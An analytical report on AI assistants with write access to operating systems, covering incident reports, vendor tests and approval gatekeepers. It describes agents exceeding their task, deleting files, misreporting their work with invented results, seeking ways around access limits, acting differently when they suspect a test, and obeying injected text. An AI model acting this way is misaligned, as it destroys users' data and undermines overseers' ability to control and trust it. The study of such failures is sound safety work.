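Write access can range from switching on dark mode to erasing the disk. It comes in four grades, which differ in what the assistant can change. The table shows which grades are enough for the Wi-Fi repair in the opening example, which turns off the card's power saving.

| Grade | What the assistant can change | Could it turn off Wi-Fi power saving? |
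|---|---|---|
| Fixed actions | Settings on a list that the vendor wrote | Only if the list includes that setting |
| The user's own files | Documents, pictures and other personal files | No, because root owns the configuration file |
| System changes | Packages, services and system configuration | Yes |
| Arbitrary commands | Anything the account can change | Yes with administrator rights; otherwise it depends on the system's rules for ordinary users |

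A more limited grade of write access is not always safer. An assistant that can run any command with an ordinary user's rights may be unable to install a package, yet it can delete all of that user's documents. For someone with a single laptop, losing the documents is often worse than losing the operating system, because the user can download the system again but may have no other copy of files such as family photographs.

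### Fixed actions

The agent in Windows Settings has the narrowest write access. A user types a complaint such as "my mouse pointer is too small" into the Settings search box, and a small language model named Settings Mu tries to match it to an existing setting. According to Microsoft's *Exploring Windows Settings*, the model runs on the user's computer, and the app shows ordinary search results if the model can't confidently find a match. The agent changes a setting only after the user presses Apply.

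The model therefore only picks from a list, so it can pick the wrong setting but can't invent one. The list covers hundreds of settings, and users can undo any change, according to Microsoft's *Windows 11 is the home for AI on the PC* (2025). However, the hands-on test in Windows Central's *Windows 11 adds an AI agent to help you manage settings* found that an Undo option may appear if the user stays in the search box, and only for changes that support it. In the same test, the agent did not respond intelligently to every query. Administrators can turn the agent off with a Microsoft policy.

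In October 2026, Microsoft began testing the same idea in the search box on the Windows taskbar. A user can type "turn on Bluetooth" and complete the action there (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft just changed what Windows Search can do on Windows 11*). Other actions mute the computer or arrange windows. There are thousands of actions, according to *Windows Search is becoming the fastest way to control your PC* (Endicott, 2026). Microsoft is releasing the feature to volunteer testers first and plans to bring it to the Start menu in 2027.

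A list that long can include actions with serious consequences. Microsoft also plans to let Search send text messages through a connected phone, and nobody can undo a message that has reached the wrong person. The vendor can judge every action on a fixed list in advance, but someone there still has to do it.

### The user's own files

Copilot, Microsoft's general assistant, has had an experimental feature for working on local files since November 2025. As Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) describes it, the user selects "Take Action", attaches files or a folder if the task needs them, and describes the job. Copilot then creates a separate desktop and works there. Microsoft offered this version to testers outside the European Economic Area.

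Microsoft announced a broader version on 7 October 2026. It wrote that, with the user's permission, Copilot will be able to draw on information stored on the PC and act on the user's behalf. *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* (Chen, 2026) lists these actions as organising files, running diagnostics, troubleshooting, and writing code, which would run in a sandbox. Microsoft executives promised the features only "in the coming months", according to *Microsoft Touts ‘Hybrid Intelligence,’ Agent Security Push And New AI PCs* (Millward, 2026).

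The planned actions need different levels of access. Organising files requires access to the user's documents, while running diagnostics may require only reading. Code the model writes could do almost anything, so what it can access depends on the sandbox. A user who knows only that Copilot can "take action" on the PC doesn't know which of these permissions it has.

### System changes and arbitrary commands

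Packages, services and system configuration affect everyone who uses a machine, so changing them usually requires administrator rights. An assistant could have a separate tool for each kind of change, like Zhang's typed operations for Git. Red Hat chose a more general design for linux-mcp-server. When an administrator enables its script tools, which are still in developer preview, the model writes its own commands.

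How much write access the assistant has depends on its account. On Linux, an administrator can let an account use `sudo` only for a few named commands, such as restarting NetworkManager, which limits the assistant to those system changes. With unrestricted `sudo`, the same assistant could change anything on the machine.

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can also run arbitrary commands, within whatever permission rules and sandbox apply.

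### A disk with free space that accepts no files

Red Hat's main reason for going beyond fixed tools was that they can be too limited for finding the cause of a complex fault. Smith's demonstration, in which users could not create files on a disk with 9.7 GB free, shows the limitation in practice. The disk had run out of inodes, which directories need as well as files. Red Hat published the whole investigation:

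1. The model called the fixed disk tool, which confirmed the free space. The filesystem, `/app1`, was about 51% full.
2. The tool had no inode data, so the model ran `df -i /app1`, which counts inodes. All 12,583,104 were in use.
3. Smith asked which directory was responsible. The model wrote a short script that counted the files and directories in each one, and `/app1/source` turned out to hold about 12.5 million.
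4. Smith wasn't sure that it was safe to delete them, and the application's owner was unavailable. Smith therefore asked for a temporary workaround, which was to raise the limit on the share of the disk that inodes may occupy by five percentage points with a program named `xfs_growfs`. The model read the program's manual page.
5. The model looked up the current limit, which was 30%.
6. Once Smith had clicked "Allow", the model's command raised the limit to 35%.
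7. The model ran `df -i` again and found free inodes.

The disk is 51% full with 9.7 GB free, so it holds about 20 GB. On XFS, the filesystem that `xfs_growfs` adjusts, an inode normally takes up 512 bytes, so 12.6 million of them occupy about 6 GB, or 30% of the disk. Another 5% is about 1 GB, enough for roughly two million more inodes. That would restore service for a while, but an application that had already created more than 12 million files could use up the new inodes too.

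Smith presents the change as a stopgap for the same reason. The permanent repair might be to delete old files on a schedule or to change the application to create fewer of them. To apply such a repair across many machines, Smith recommends a conventional automation tool instead of the assistant.

### Reading more and changing something

Only one of the seven steps changed the system. The other six read from it, and five of those needed commands that the fixed tools did not offer. Red Hat's developers could add an inode count to the disk tool, but the count would not have identified the directory or explained the options of `xfs_growfs`. The next fault would probably require another check that nobody had foreseen. Diagnosis can therefore require commands outside a fixed tool list even when the machine needs no changes.

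This is an argument for more flexible read access. An administrator could let the model write its own commands but run them under an account or in a sandbox that can't alter the filesystem. The five commands would probably still have worked if the account could read the directories. This offers less certainty than a fixed list, and the model may see more private data, but it doesn't require permission to change the disk's settings.

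Smith also argues that an assistant can need write access just to find the cause of a fault. With the Wi-Fi fault, for example, the logs might fit either a card that sleeps too often or a failing router. Turning off power saving and waiting to see whether the connection still drops would help to tell them apart, while more read-only checks might not.

In the inode case, `df -i` revealed the cause before anyone changed anything. The case is therefore good evidence that an assistant may need to read more than its designers expected, but much weaker evidence that it needs to make changes to diagnose a fault.

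The outcome also owed much to Smith, who realised that someone might still need the files, chose the workaround, and named the program to use. An assistant with the same permissions, told only to make the disk usable again, might have deleted 12.5 million files. Red Hat chose the scenario and described one successful run, so the demonstration can't show how often an assistant would choose well without guidance like Smith's.

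### Canonical's argument and its critics

Seager, who leads Ubuntu engineering at Canonical, made a more general case for letting agents act, which the company published in April 2026. Seager argued that giving an agent part of a system administrator's work "does not necessarily introduce an entirely new class of risk". Companies that run important servers already restrict who may change them and keep records of what each person does. An agent could work under the same restrictions, with permission only to read or narrow permission for particular actions, while the system recorded its decisions and their results. On this view, people need to trust the controls around the agent more than the agent itself.

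The argument is convincing for a company with a well-run group of servers, because a file permission blocks a forbidden change whether a person or a program attempts it. Such a company could reasonably let an agent carry out scheduled maintenance, one of Seager's examples, with permission for only those tasks.

This argument is less convincing for a personal laptop, which may have few controls for an assistant to inherit. The owner can usually do anything with `sudo`, seldom reads an audit log, and has no colleague to approve changes. Yet Seager's Wi-Fi example is a typical laptop problem. As part of its answer, Canonical distributes models as *snaps*, Ubuntu packages that run in a sandbox, and Ubuntu 26.04 can ask the user before a snap gets certain permissions. This gives the laptop some of the controls a company would have but leaves the decisions to the owner.

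Agents also make a kind of mistake that controls for human staff weren't designed for. A model might obey an instruction it finds in a log file, which an engineer would not normally do. Inherited permissions would limit the damage, but the agent could still misuse any permission it had. Seager allows for this with the word "necessarily", and an organisation that adopts the argument should also allow for it.

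Users replying to Seager raised other objections. One asked for a way to disable AI everywhere, including in Wi-Fi troubleshooting. Seager rejected a "global AI killswitch" because people install software on Ubuntu in so many ways that it would be hard to build one that worked as described. Several users wanted every AI feature to be off by default. Others worried about privacy, energy use and the copyrighted works in training data. One user feared that background processes would make Ubuntu unsuitable for older computers, and pointed out that its stated memory requirement had already risen from 4 GB to 6 GB.

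Some thought Ubuntu had missed a chance to welcome people who were leaving Windows partly to get away from AI. One person who had used Ubuntu for about 20 years planned to move to Debian in 2027. Others in the thread were supportive, including one who had been reluctant to use AI but now found that it made some tasks much easier and had used it to translate their message.

Nearly all of these objections apply equally to a read-only assistant. A local model uses the same memory whether or not it can edit files, and a cloud model can receive private data in either case. Making AI optional addresses the complaint that Canonical is imposing it on people, but it doesn't settle what an agent may change after someone has turned it on, which is the subject of Seager's argument.

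### What Ubuntu has released since

Canonical's first release after the April post needed hardly any write access. Ubuntu 26.10, released on 15 October, includes a preview of Myna, an opt-in dictation feature that runs its models on the user's own machine (Canonical, 2026). Seager said Canonical had started with accessibility so that everyone could use the new features from the beginning. Canonical plans to include Myna by default as Ubuntu 28.04 approaches.

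The company also described a future desktop on which people say what they want to achieve. A developer might ask why some tests are failing, and Ubuntu would analyse the results, find the relevant code and open the necessary tools, which is mostly reading.

The same month, the Canonical engineer Didier Roche-Tolomelli published a mock-up of a *launcher*, a box for finding files and starting programs. The mock-up could not change anything on the computer, but it simulated an assistant that could. *Canonical engineer mocks up an Ubuntu launcher that uses AI* (Sneddon, 2026) describes its demonstrations. In one, the assistant set a picture as the wallpaper and matched the system's accent colour to it, which would need only fixed actions. In another, it searched for programs that could open an e-book and displayed them with install buttons.

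Installing a program changes the system, but the assistant in the mock-up did not need permission to make that change. The model suggested programs, the user pressed a button, and ordinary software would have done the installation. This arrangement could handle many everyday requests without giving the model shell access.

On 24 November, Roche-Tolomelli announced that a real launcher was in development and already partly working. According to Ubuntu's *Beyond a launcher* (2026), the launcher will work without AI, users must opt in to any AI features, and the standard installation will not include large model files. Models will run on the user's machine by default. The first version the public can install is due in January 2027. These plans meet the demand for AI to be optional, but they don't include the global switch that Seager had rejected.

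The announcement also promises isolation strict enough that agents "cannot compromise your host system". That is difficult to combine with useful write access, because a completely isolated assistant could not install a package or repair the Wi-Fi. Software outside the sandbox would have to accept some requests from the assistant, and the launcher's safety will depend largely on which requests it accepts. The announcement does not list them, but Ubuntu intends to explain the design in January.

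### Ease of use and time saved

Microsoft justified the Settings agent mainly by ease of use. Its *Introducing a new generation of Windows experiences* (2025) called finding and changing settings one of the most common frustrations users reported. The two sample requests, controlling the PC by voice and enlarging the mouse pointer, both concerned accessibility. A person who can't see the pointer well may need the pointer to reach the setting that enlarges it. The agent could remove that obstacle with a single fixed action, so this argument doesn't support access to files or a shell. Dictation needs even less access because it only enters text.

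Accessibility can justify a higher grade. Suppose someone who controls a computer by voice needs the Wi-Fi repair. A read-only assistant would display the `sed` command, and dictating its slashes, quotation marks and file path would be slow and prone to error. An assistant that could make the change on request would help this person considerably. A fixed action for power saving would also help, with much less risk, but only if someone had already built it.

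Measurements of time saved are scarce. Microsoft gave none when it introduced the Settings agent, and Red Hat's account of the inode case contains no timings. Microsoft did report that the new Windows Search performed better and used less memory in early tests, but those results measure the program's efficiency rather than how quickly people finish their tasks.

The inode case suggests that flexible reading probably saves more time than write access for a single repair by an experienced administrator. Most of the work was finding the cause and looking up the right option, which the assistant did by reading. Permission to make the change saved Smith from typing one command, and Smith still had to approve it.

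Write access should save more time on long jobs. Seager gives the example of setting up a secure server for sharing code among developers, which involves installing packages, writing configuration files and starting services. Copying each command by hand would be tedious, and a novice might give up. Such jobs are the strongest time-saving argument for letting an assistant make system changes or run arbitrary commands. But the assistant saves the most time when it runs unsupervised, which means nobody can catch a mistake before the next command runs.

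## How assistants with write access go wrong, and how often

An assistant that works unsupervised can damage a machine without an attacker and without a software crash. In most documented losses, the computer did exactly what the command told it to do, and the mistake lay in the choice of command. That mistake usually has one or more of five causes:

- The model misreads the request.
- It has a wrong belief about the machine's state.
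- It aims a correct command at the wrong target.
- It goes beyond the task.
- It follows text that somebody planted.

### Misreadings, wrong beliefs and wrong targets

People usually describe the result they want and leave the method to the assistant, so a short request can have both a harmless and a destructive reading. OpenAI's safety notes on the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex give "clean the folder" as an example of a simple instruction that can hide a dangerous command. The shell doesn't prevent this, because a deletion command is valid whatever the user meant. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of damage by coding agents, including cases where users asked an agent to archive or rename files and it deleted them.

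A model can interpret a request correctly and still get it wrong because of a false assumption about the machine. Its only information about the machine is the text in the conversation, and it tends to fill gaps with what is usual on other machines. In Duffy's Wi-Fi test, the advice to use `apt` on Fedora was probably this kind of error.

With write access, the same kind of error can destroy data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a case from August 2026 in which a developer asked an agent for a backup. The agent seems to have been using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the folder `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. It apparently mistook the unfamiliar path for a backup that it had put in the wrong place. It then deleted the developer's entire profile folder with `rm -rf`, which removes a folder and all its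 contents without asking for confirmation. Listing the folder first would probably have exposed the mistake.

Even when the model has the right plan, a name in its command can refer to the wrong file or folder. On Linux and macOS, the shell replaces `~` with the location of the user's home folder. Zhong and colleagues cite an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the home folder instead. Writing the name as `./~` would have avoided this.

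Windows *junctions* pose a similar risk. A junction is a folder that points to another folder, and a deletion that follows the pointer removes the files in that other folder. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes such a loss from September 2026. The agent was Claude Code, and the deletion took just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*.

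### Going beyond the task

A model can also do more than the user allowed even when it interprets the request correctly and has accurate information about the machine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers), numbered 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without checking with the user. It stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later reported that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone.

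OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness to finish the task and to the model reading instructions as allowing anything not clearly prohibited. The company found the behaviour more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5, although the absolute rate stayed low. It suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings caused part of the increase. Persistence also makes an agent useful on a long repair, so a vendor can't simply remove it.

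Users report similar behaviour on servers. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the Codex user lasertiger put the cost of the accident at more than $10,000. On most Linux systems, systemd starts and supervises all the services, so damage to it can leave a machine unable to start. The report is one customer's account, but rebooting a server is among the simplest tasks in system administration.

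### Injected text and Microsoft's warning

The remaining cause requires an attacker. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), a guide to the preview of AI agents in Windows, warns that malicious content in a document or a program's interface can override an agent's instructions, which could lead to data theft or the installation of malware. EchoLeak demonstrated the data theft, which doesn't require changing the machine. Installing malware does, so write access adds a second kind of harm to the same attack.

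The attack works because the model receives the user's request and the document's contents as one body of text and has no reliable way to tell instructions from information. Suppose a user asks an agent to sort the Downloads folder, and one of the files contains an instruction to run an installer before continuing. The agent has to read the file to sort it, and if the model treats the instruction as part of the job, the agent runs the installer.

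Some Windows agents, including Copilot Actions, work by looking at the screen and then clicking and typing, so words in an advertisement or a dialog box can reach the model just as words in a file do. Agents in the preview can ask for read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The same permission therefore covers files from strangers and the user's own files. Microsoft leaves the feature off by default, lets only an administrator turn it on, and asks people to understand the risks first.

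Outside text can do harm even if it doesn't trick the model. Zhang and colleagues gathered 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Some describe ordinary programming errors that let untrusted data alter a shell command or file path. Untrusted text can also enter the agent's stored memory and take effect in a later conversation, when the user has no reason to connect the result with the original document.

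### Three losses in detail

Google Antigravity is a program for writing software with the help of an agent. In November 2025, a user named publicly as Tassos M asked it to clear a project's cache, the temporary files that a project can rebuild. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* gives the command that reportedly ran:

```
rmdir /s /q d:\
```

On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` also removes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The path should have pointed to the cache folder but instead pointed to the whole D: drive. The user said attempts to recover the files had largely failed, and Google said it was investigating.

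Google's Antigravity agent was in Turbo mode when it deleted a developer's drive, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, which blames a misreading of the request. The command suggests that the agent instead chose the wrong target, since the user did want something deleted. The evidence is one person's account, first posted on Reddit. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) described the deletion as part of a "troubling trend" among such tools. In July 2026, *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reported that Antigravity had wiped the C: drive of a Windows 11 laptop and that all its data was permanently lost.

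The same month, GPT-5.6 deleted some OpenAI customers' files. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the investor Matt Shumer said it had deleted almost all the files on a Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos said it had deleted an entire production database.

Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. In the most common case, the model tried to set up a temporary folder for its own work by changing `HOME`, the variable that tells programs where the user's home folder is. It then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen, for example, if the new value applies in one shell but the deletion runs in another, where `$HOME` still points to the real folder.

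Techzine reported that the deletions mostly occurred in full-access mode, with the sandbox and automatic review both off. The Decoder described the losses the two developers reported as irreversible. OpenAI told users that such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in an unprotected mode, and promised more safeguards. OpenAI's explanation fits the loss of Shumer's files better than the loss of a production database, which would not normally be in a developer's home folder.

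Sebastien Guillemot lost data in August 2026 during a test of a deletion safeguard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Guillemot was tired of agents leaving junk in `/tmp`, the Linux folder for temporary files, and asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own subfolder and empty it afterwards. Fable proposed first checking whether an agent was still running, but Guillemot found the resulting code too complicated.

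Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Anthropic's software classified the script as risky and downgraded the model, first to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 tested how the deletion command would treat `/tmp` and the home folder. A collision between variables turned the test into a real deletion, and Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch of models may have contributed. But the test was dangerous with any model, because it used a working deletion command on a computer with real files. The same error on a disposable virtual machine would not have deleted Guillemot's data.

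### What 290 public reports contain

Individual cases show how a loss can happen but not which causes are common. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 agent programs. They excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. Confirmed harm appeared in 158 reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a weakness without demonstrated harm in 83.

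The researchers sorted the causes by whether they lay with the model, the software around it, or the user's review of its actions. Many reports had more than one cause, so the counts overlap:

| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Any fault in the model's behaviour | 168 |
| – pursued the wrong goal | 76 |
| – exceeded the scope of the task | 50 |
| – used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| – did not follow an instruction | 56 |
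| – followed injected text | 21 |
| Failed or unsuitable limits in the surrounding software | 218 |
| Automatic or uninformed approval by the user | 105 |

These categories roughly match four of the five causes above, with incorrect tool use covering many of the wrong targets. Wrong beliefs about the machine have no row of their own and are probably spread over several. In 28 of the reports about instructions, the instruction was no longer in the model's context. The software shortens the conversation when a session grows long, which can remove a rule such as "always quote paths", and a better model would not solve that problem by itself.

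Ordinary mistakes far outnumber injection in these reports. That helps someone decide what to guard against on a laptop, but the reports probably undercount injection, because victims who never notice a theft can't report it.

In the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, overwriting was the most common operation, at 44%, followed by deletion at 39% and leaks of secrets at 17%. The harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on in 42% of the reports, and 15% involved system files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

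In 68% of the reports that recorded what the agent did after the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account, such as invented test results. This is especially worrying for unsupervised work, because a user who reads only the final summary may not learn of the damage.

These percentages are shares of reported incidents, so they don't show how often assistants fail. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and Codex for 61, but we can't tell which is more dangerous without knowing how many sessions each had. People are also more likely to report a lost drive than a file they restored in a minute, so permanent losses probably make up a smaller share of all mistakes than of reported ones.

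### Error rates in tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives rates of unintended outcomes for agents working in email, web browsers, project management and other office software. The testers deliberately made the tasks hazardous, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. They ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user. The table gives the overall rate and the rates for the kinds of outcome most relevant to an operating system.

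| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the newer model, released only two months after GPT-5.6. The overall rate also includes unauthorised purchases and data leaks, which were more common than destruction. The policy did not reduce service disruption, perhaps because a model can't request confirmation for a disruption it hasn't predicted. Differences this small may also be due to chance.

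In an earlier test, OpenAI placed a user's own changes in the way of a coding task to see whether the model would preserve them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below GPT-5.5 at 0.88. Both scored 0.44 on a stricter measure that also required a correct solution. A model that doesn't finish the task can more easily leave the user's work intact, so a safety score alone can make it look better than it is.

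The best available estimate for ordinary work comes from a simulation. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own use of Codex and had each model redo the final turn of the conversation, while another model simulated the results of tool calls. A monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra at level 3 or above 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times (0.135%).

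In one flagged run, a user had asked for a helper that would run hourly to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. This caused no immediate damage, but it left fewer safeguards against later mistakes. Milder flags, for faults such as overstating success, were far more common, occurring in 13.6% of Astra's tasks.

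Explicit prohibitions seem to help, though few people who ask an assistant to fix their Wi-Fi will list everything it must not touch. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500.

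The machine can also impose a limit, for example by denying access to a file. In another test, OpenAI started its models on office tasks just after they had hit such a limit. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the test left out safeguards that would probably have stopped many of the attempts, so neither figure predicts how often a model would get past a limit in normal use. The figures are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely to try than GPT-5.6 Sol.

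Assistants have also become better at resisting injection, but some attacks still succeed. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 selected attacks on agents doing coding and computer tasks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI warns that finding no failures in a test doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated an earlier security incident involving OpenAI's models, was not encouraged by a drop in specific kinds of misbehaviour from a high rate to almost zero.

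### From one command to two hundred

A low error rate per command can still add up to a high risk over a long job. Let *p* be the chance that one command does harm. The chance that it does no harm is 1 − *p*. If the commands are independent, the chance that *n* of them all do no harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one harmful command is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

| Chance of harm per command | 5 commands | 200 commands | 1,000 commands |
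|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 2% | 10% |

Both values of *p* are illustrative rather than measured, and show how the length of a job affects the risk. The Wi-Fi repair might need five commands, and many people would accept the risk at either error rate. Setting up a server could take 200, and an 18% chance of damage would be hard to accept on a machine without backups. Long jobs, where write access saves the most time, therefore need the lowest error rate.

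By the same formula, if OpenAI's simulated rate for Astra held in normal use, a person who gave it 1,000 tasks would have about a 47% chance of at least one level 3 incident. At the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be 74%. Many of these incidents would involve misused permissions rather than lost files. The rate also comes from OpenAI's own staff, whose work differs from a home user's.

One error by an agent makes the next more likely, although the formula treats errors as independent. Once a wrong belief has entered the conversation, later commands build on it, as happened with the three virtual machines. The risk per command also varies widely, since most commands in a diagnosis only read, and a few deletions carry most of the danger. The assumption fails completely when an instruction is injected, because an attacker then chooses the harmful command.

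If errors aren't independent, the exact chance that a job goes wrong is unknown, but it has limits. When each of 200 commands has a 0.001 chance of doing harm, the chance of at least one harmful command is at most 20%, the sum of the separate chances. It reaches 20% only if no job ever contains two harmful commands. It is lowest, at 0.1%, if all the errors fall in the same few jobs and every command in those jobs does harm. The 18% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case for how often a job goes wrong. It doesn't measure how much harm a bad job does, which increases when errors cluster.

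Very low error rates are hard to confirm. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.0001, a tester would need about 30,000 commands in a row without harm, on machines like those the assistant will serve.

### People break systems too

A list of accidents by assistants doesn't prove that they are worse than the people they would replace. Defenders of write access can reply that human administrators also destroy data, often in the same ways. GitLab reported that in January 2017 one of its engineers mistook one server for another and deleted the data folder of a live database, losing about six hours of data.

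It also doesn't prove that assistants are as good as human engineers. Assistants can obey instructions planted in text they read, which few engineers would do. A person's slip usually affects one machine, but a fault in a popular model can recur wherever people use it, as the GPT-5.6 deletions did. Speed matters less than the headlines suggest, because a human who typed the same deletion command would lose the files just as quickly.

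A fair comparison would give people and assistants the same faults to repair on identical machines, with the same permissions and safeguards. Trained administrators would repair the servers, and ordinary owners would repair the laptops. Someone would then inspect each machine for damage, including damage the operator had missed, and record how serious it was and whether it could be reversed. The study would also have to count successful repairs, because an operator could avoid causing any damage by doing nothing. To compare write-access assistants with read-only ones, it would also need a group of people who carry out a read-only assistant's advice by hand.

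No study appears to have compared how often assistants and human administrators cause serious damage. The tests described above compare models only with other models, and the incident reports have no human control group. Cost is probably one reason. Suppose that administrators caused serious damage in 0.1% of tasks and assistants in 0.2%. Researchers would need about 23,500 tasks in each group to detect that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. OpenAI could simulate more than that for a model, but few organisations could pay administrators to do the same. A company could compare its own records of changes made by staff and by agents, but it would probably have given the agents the easier jobs.

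## Approval of commands by people and by other models

Vendors say that an assistant that makes mistakes can still have write access if someone approves each change before it happens. This assumes that the approver sees what the command will really do, understands it, and pays attention every time. The approver can be a person or a second model, and Red Hat's linux-mcp-server uses both.

### Red Hat's two approvals

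To run a script, the assistant's model submits the script, a description in plain words, and a flag that indicates whether the script is read-only. For the Wi-Fi repair, the description might be "Turn off Wi-Fi power saving", and the read-only flag would be false.

The gatekeeper, a chat model that the administrator chooses, then compares the script with its description and looks for malicious code. According to RHEL Lightspeed, it also checks that the code is clear and that a script marked read-only is in fact read-only. The gatekeeper's fixed policy lets scripts install software only from repositories already set up on the machine and forbids all other downloads from the internet.

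The gatekeeper returns a status and an explanation. `OK` means the script passed, and the other statuses include `BAD_DESCRIPTION`, `POLICY`, `UNCLEAR` and `DANGEROUS`. If the gatekeeper objects, the assistant's model can use the explanation to correct the script and resubmit it. A read-only script that passes runs at once. If a script that passes would change the system, the client shows the person the description and, optionally, the exact commands, and waits for the person to click "Allow".

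An administrator can require confirmation for read-only scripts too, but RHEL Lightspeed advises against it because too many prompts cause "approval fatigue". That is sensible, but it means that whether a person sees a script depends on the gatekeeper. If the assistant's model labels a script that makes changes as read-only and the gatekeeper misses the error, nobody gets a prompt. The choice of gatekeeper is therefore important, but the documentation shows question marks instead of scores for the three models it says the developers have tested.

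The gatekeeper compares the script with its description, not with the user's request. In the inode case, a script that deleted 12.5 million files could have had an accurate description. The gatekeeper might still have flagged it as dangerous, but it had no way to check whether anyone needed the files.

### Seeing what a command will do

An approval prompt usually shows the text of a command, but the command's effect also depends on the machine. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete temporary build files and rebuild a program. A file in the project, the Makefile, determines what `clean` deletes. In one of the paper's two example projects it deletes only the build folder, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history. An approver who reads only the command can't tell which will happen. The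 GPT-5.6 deletions involved a similar problem, because the text `$HOME` doesn't show which folder it stands for.

To measure the problem, the researchers built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that used the same command but a harmless tool. Without approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which judges a command from the conversation, lowered this only to 62.7%. The researchers' own reviewer model, given the full conversation, lowered it to 17.6% but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

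Caper first runs the command in a container with no network access. The reviewer then gets a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command read any passwords. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. With this report, harm fell to 7.8%, and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. The reviewer was the same model as before, so the gain came from the information in the report.

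People could use such a report too, because "This will delete your source code" is much easier to judge than `make clean`. But a trial run can't cover everything an operating-system assistant does. A container has no Wi-Fi card of its own, so restarting NetworkManager there wouldn't show whether the real connection would still work afterward. The researchers also didn't test Caper against attackers who had adapted to it.

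### A newcomer and a long script

Seeing the right text doesn't help an approver who can't read it. Suppose a newcomer to Linux asks an assistant to stop the Wi-Fi from dropping, and it proposes an 80-line script to turn off power saving. Halfway down are these lines:

```
CONF=/etc/NetworkManager/conf.d
cp -r "$CONF" /root/nm-backup
sed -i 's/3/2/' "$CONF"/*.conf
systemctl restart NetworkManager
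```

The script turns off power saving and makes a backup, but `*.conf` applies the edit to every configuration file in the folder, changing the first 3 on each line. If one of those files contains the address of a server that looks up website names, the machine may be unable to open websites. An experienced administrator might notice the asterisk, but the newcomer sees a page of code under a sentence that matches the request and will probably click "Allow".

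Red Hat's tool description includes an instruction to write short scripts that are easy to review, and the server runs Bash scripts in a strict mode that stops them after most errors, according to RHEL Lightspeed. This design helps a little, but strict mode wouldn't stop this script, because every command in it succeeds. The gatekeeper might catch the mistake, but the newcomer's click adds no protection because it only confirms that they want power saving off.

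In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 59% rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding.
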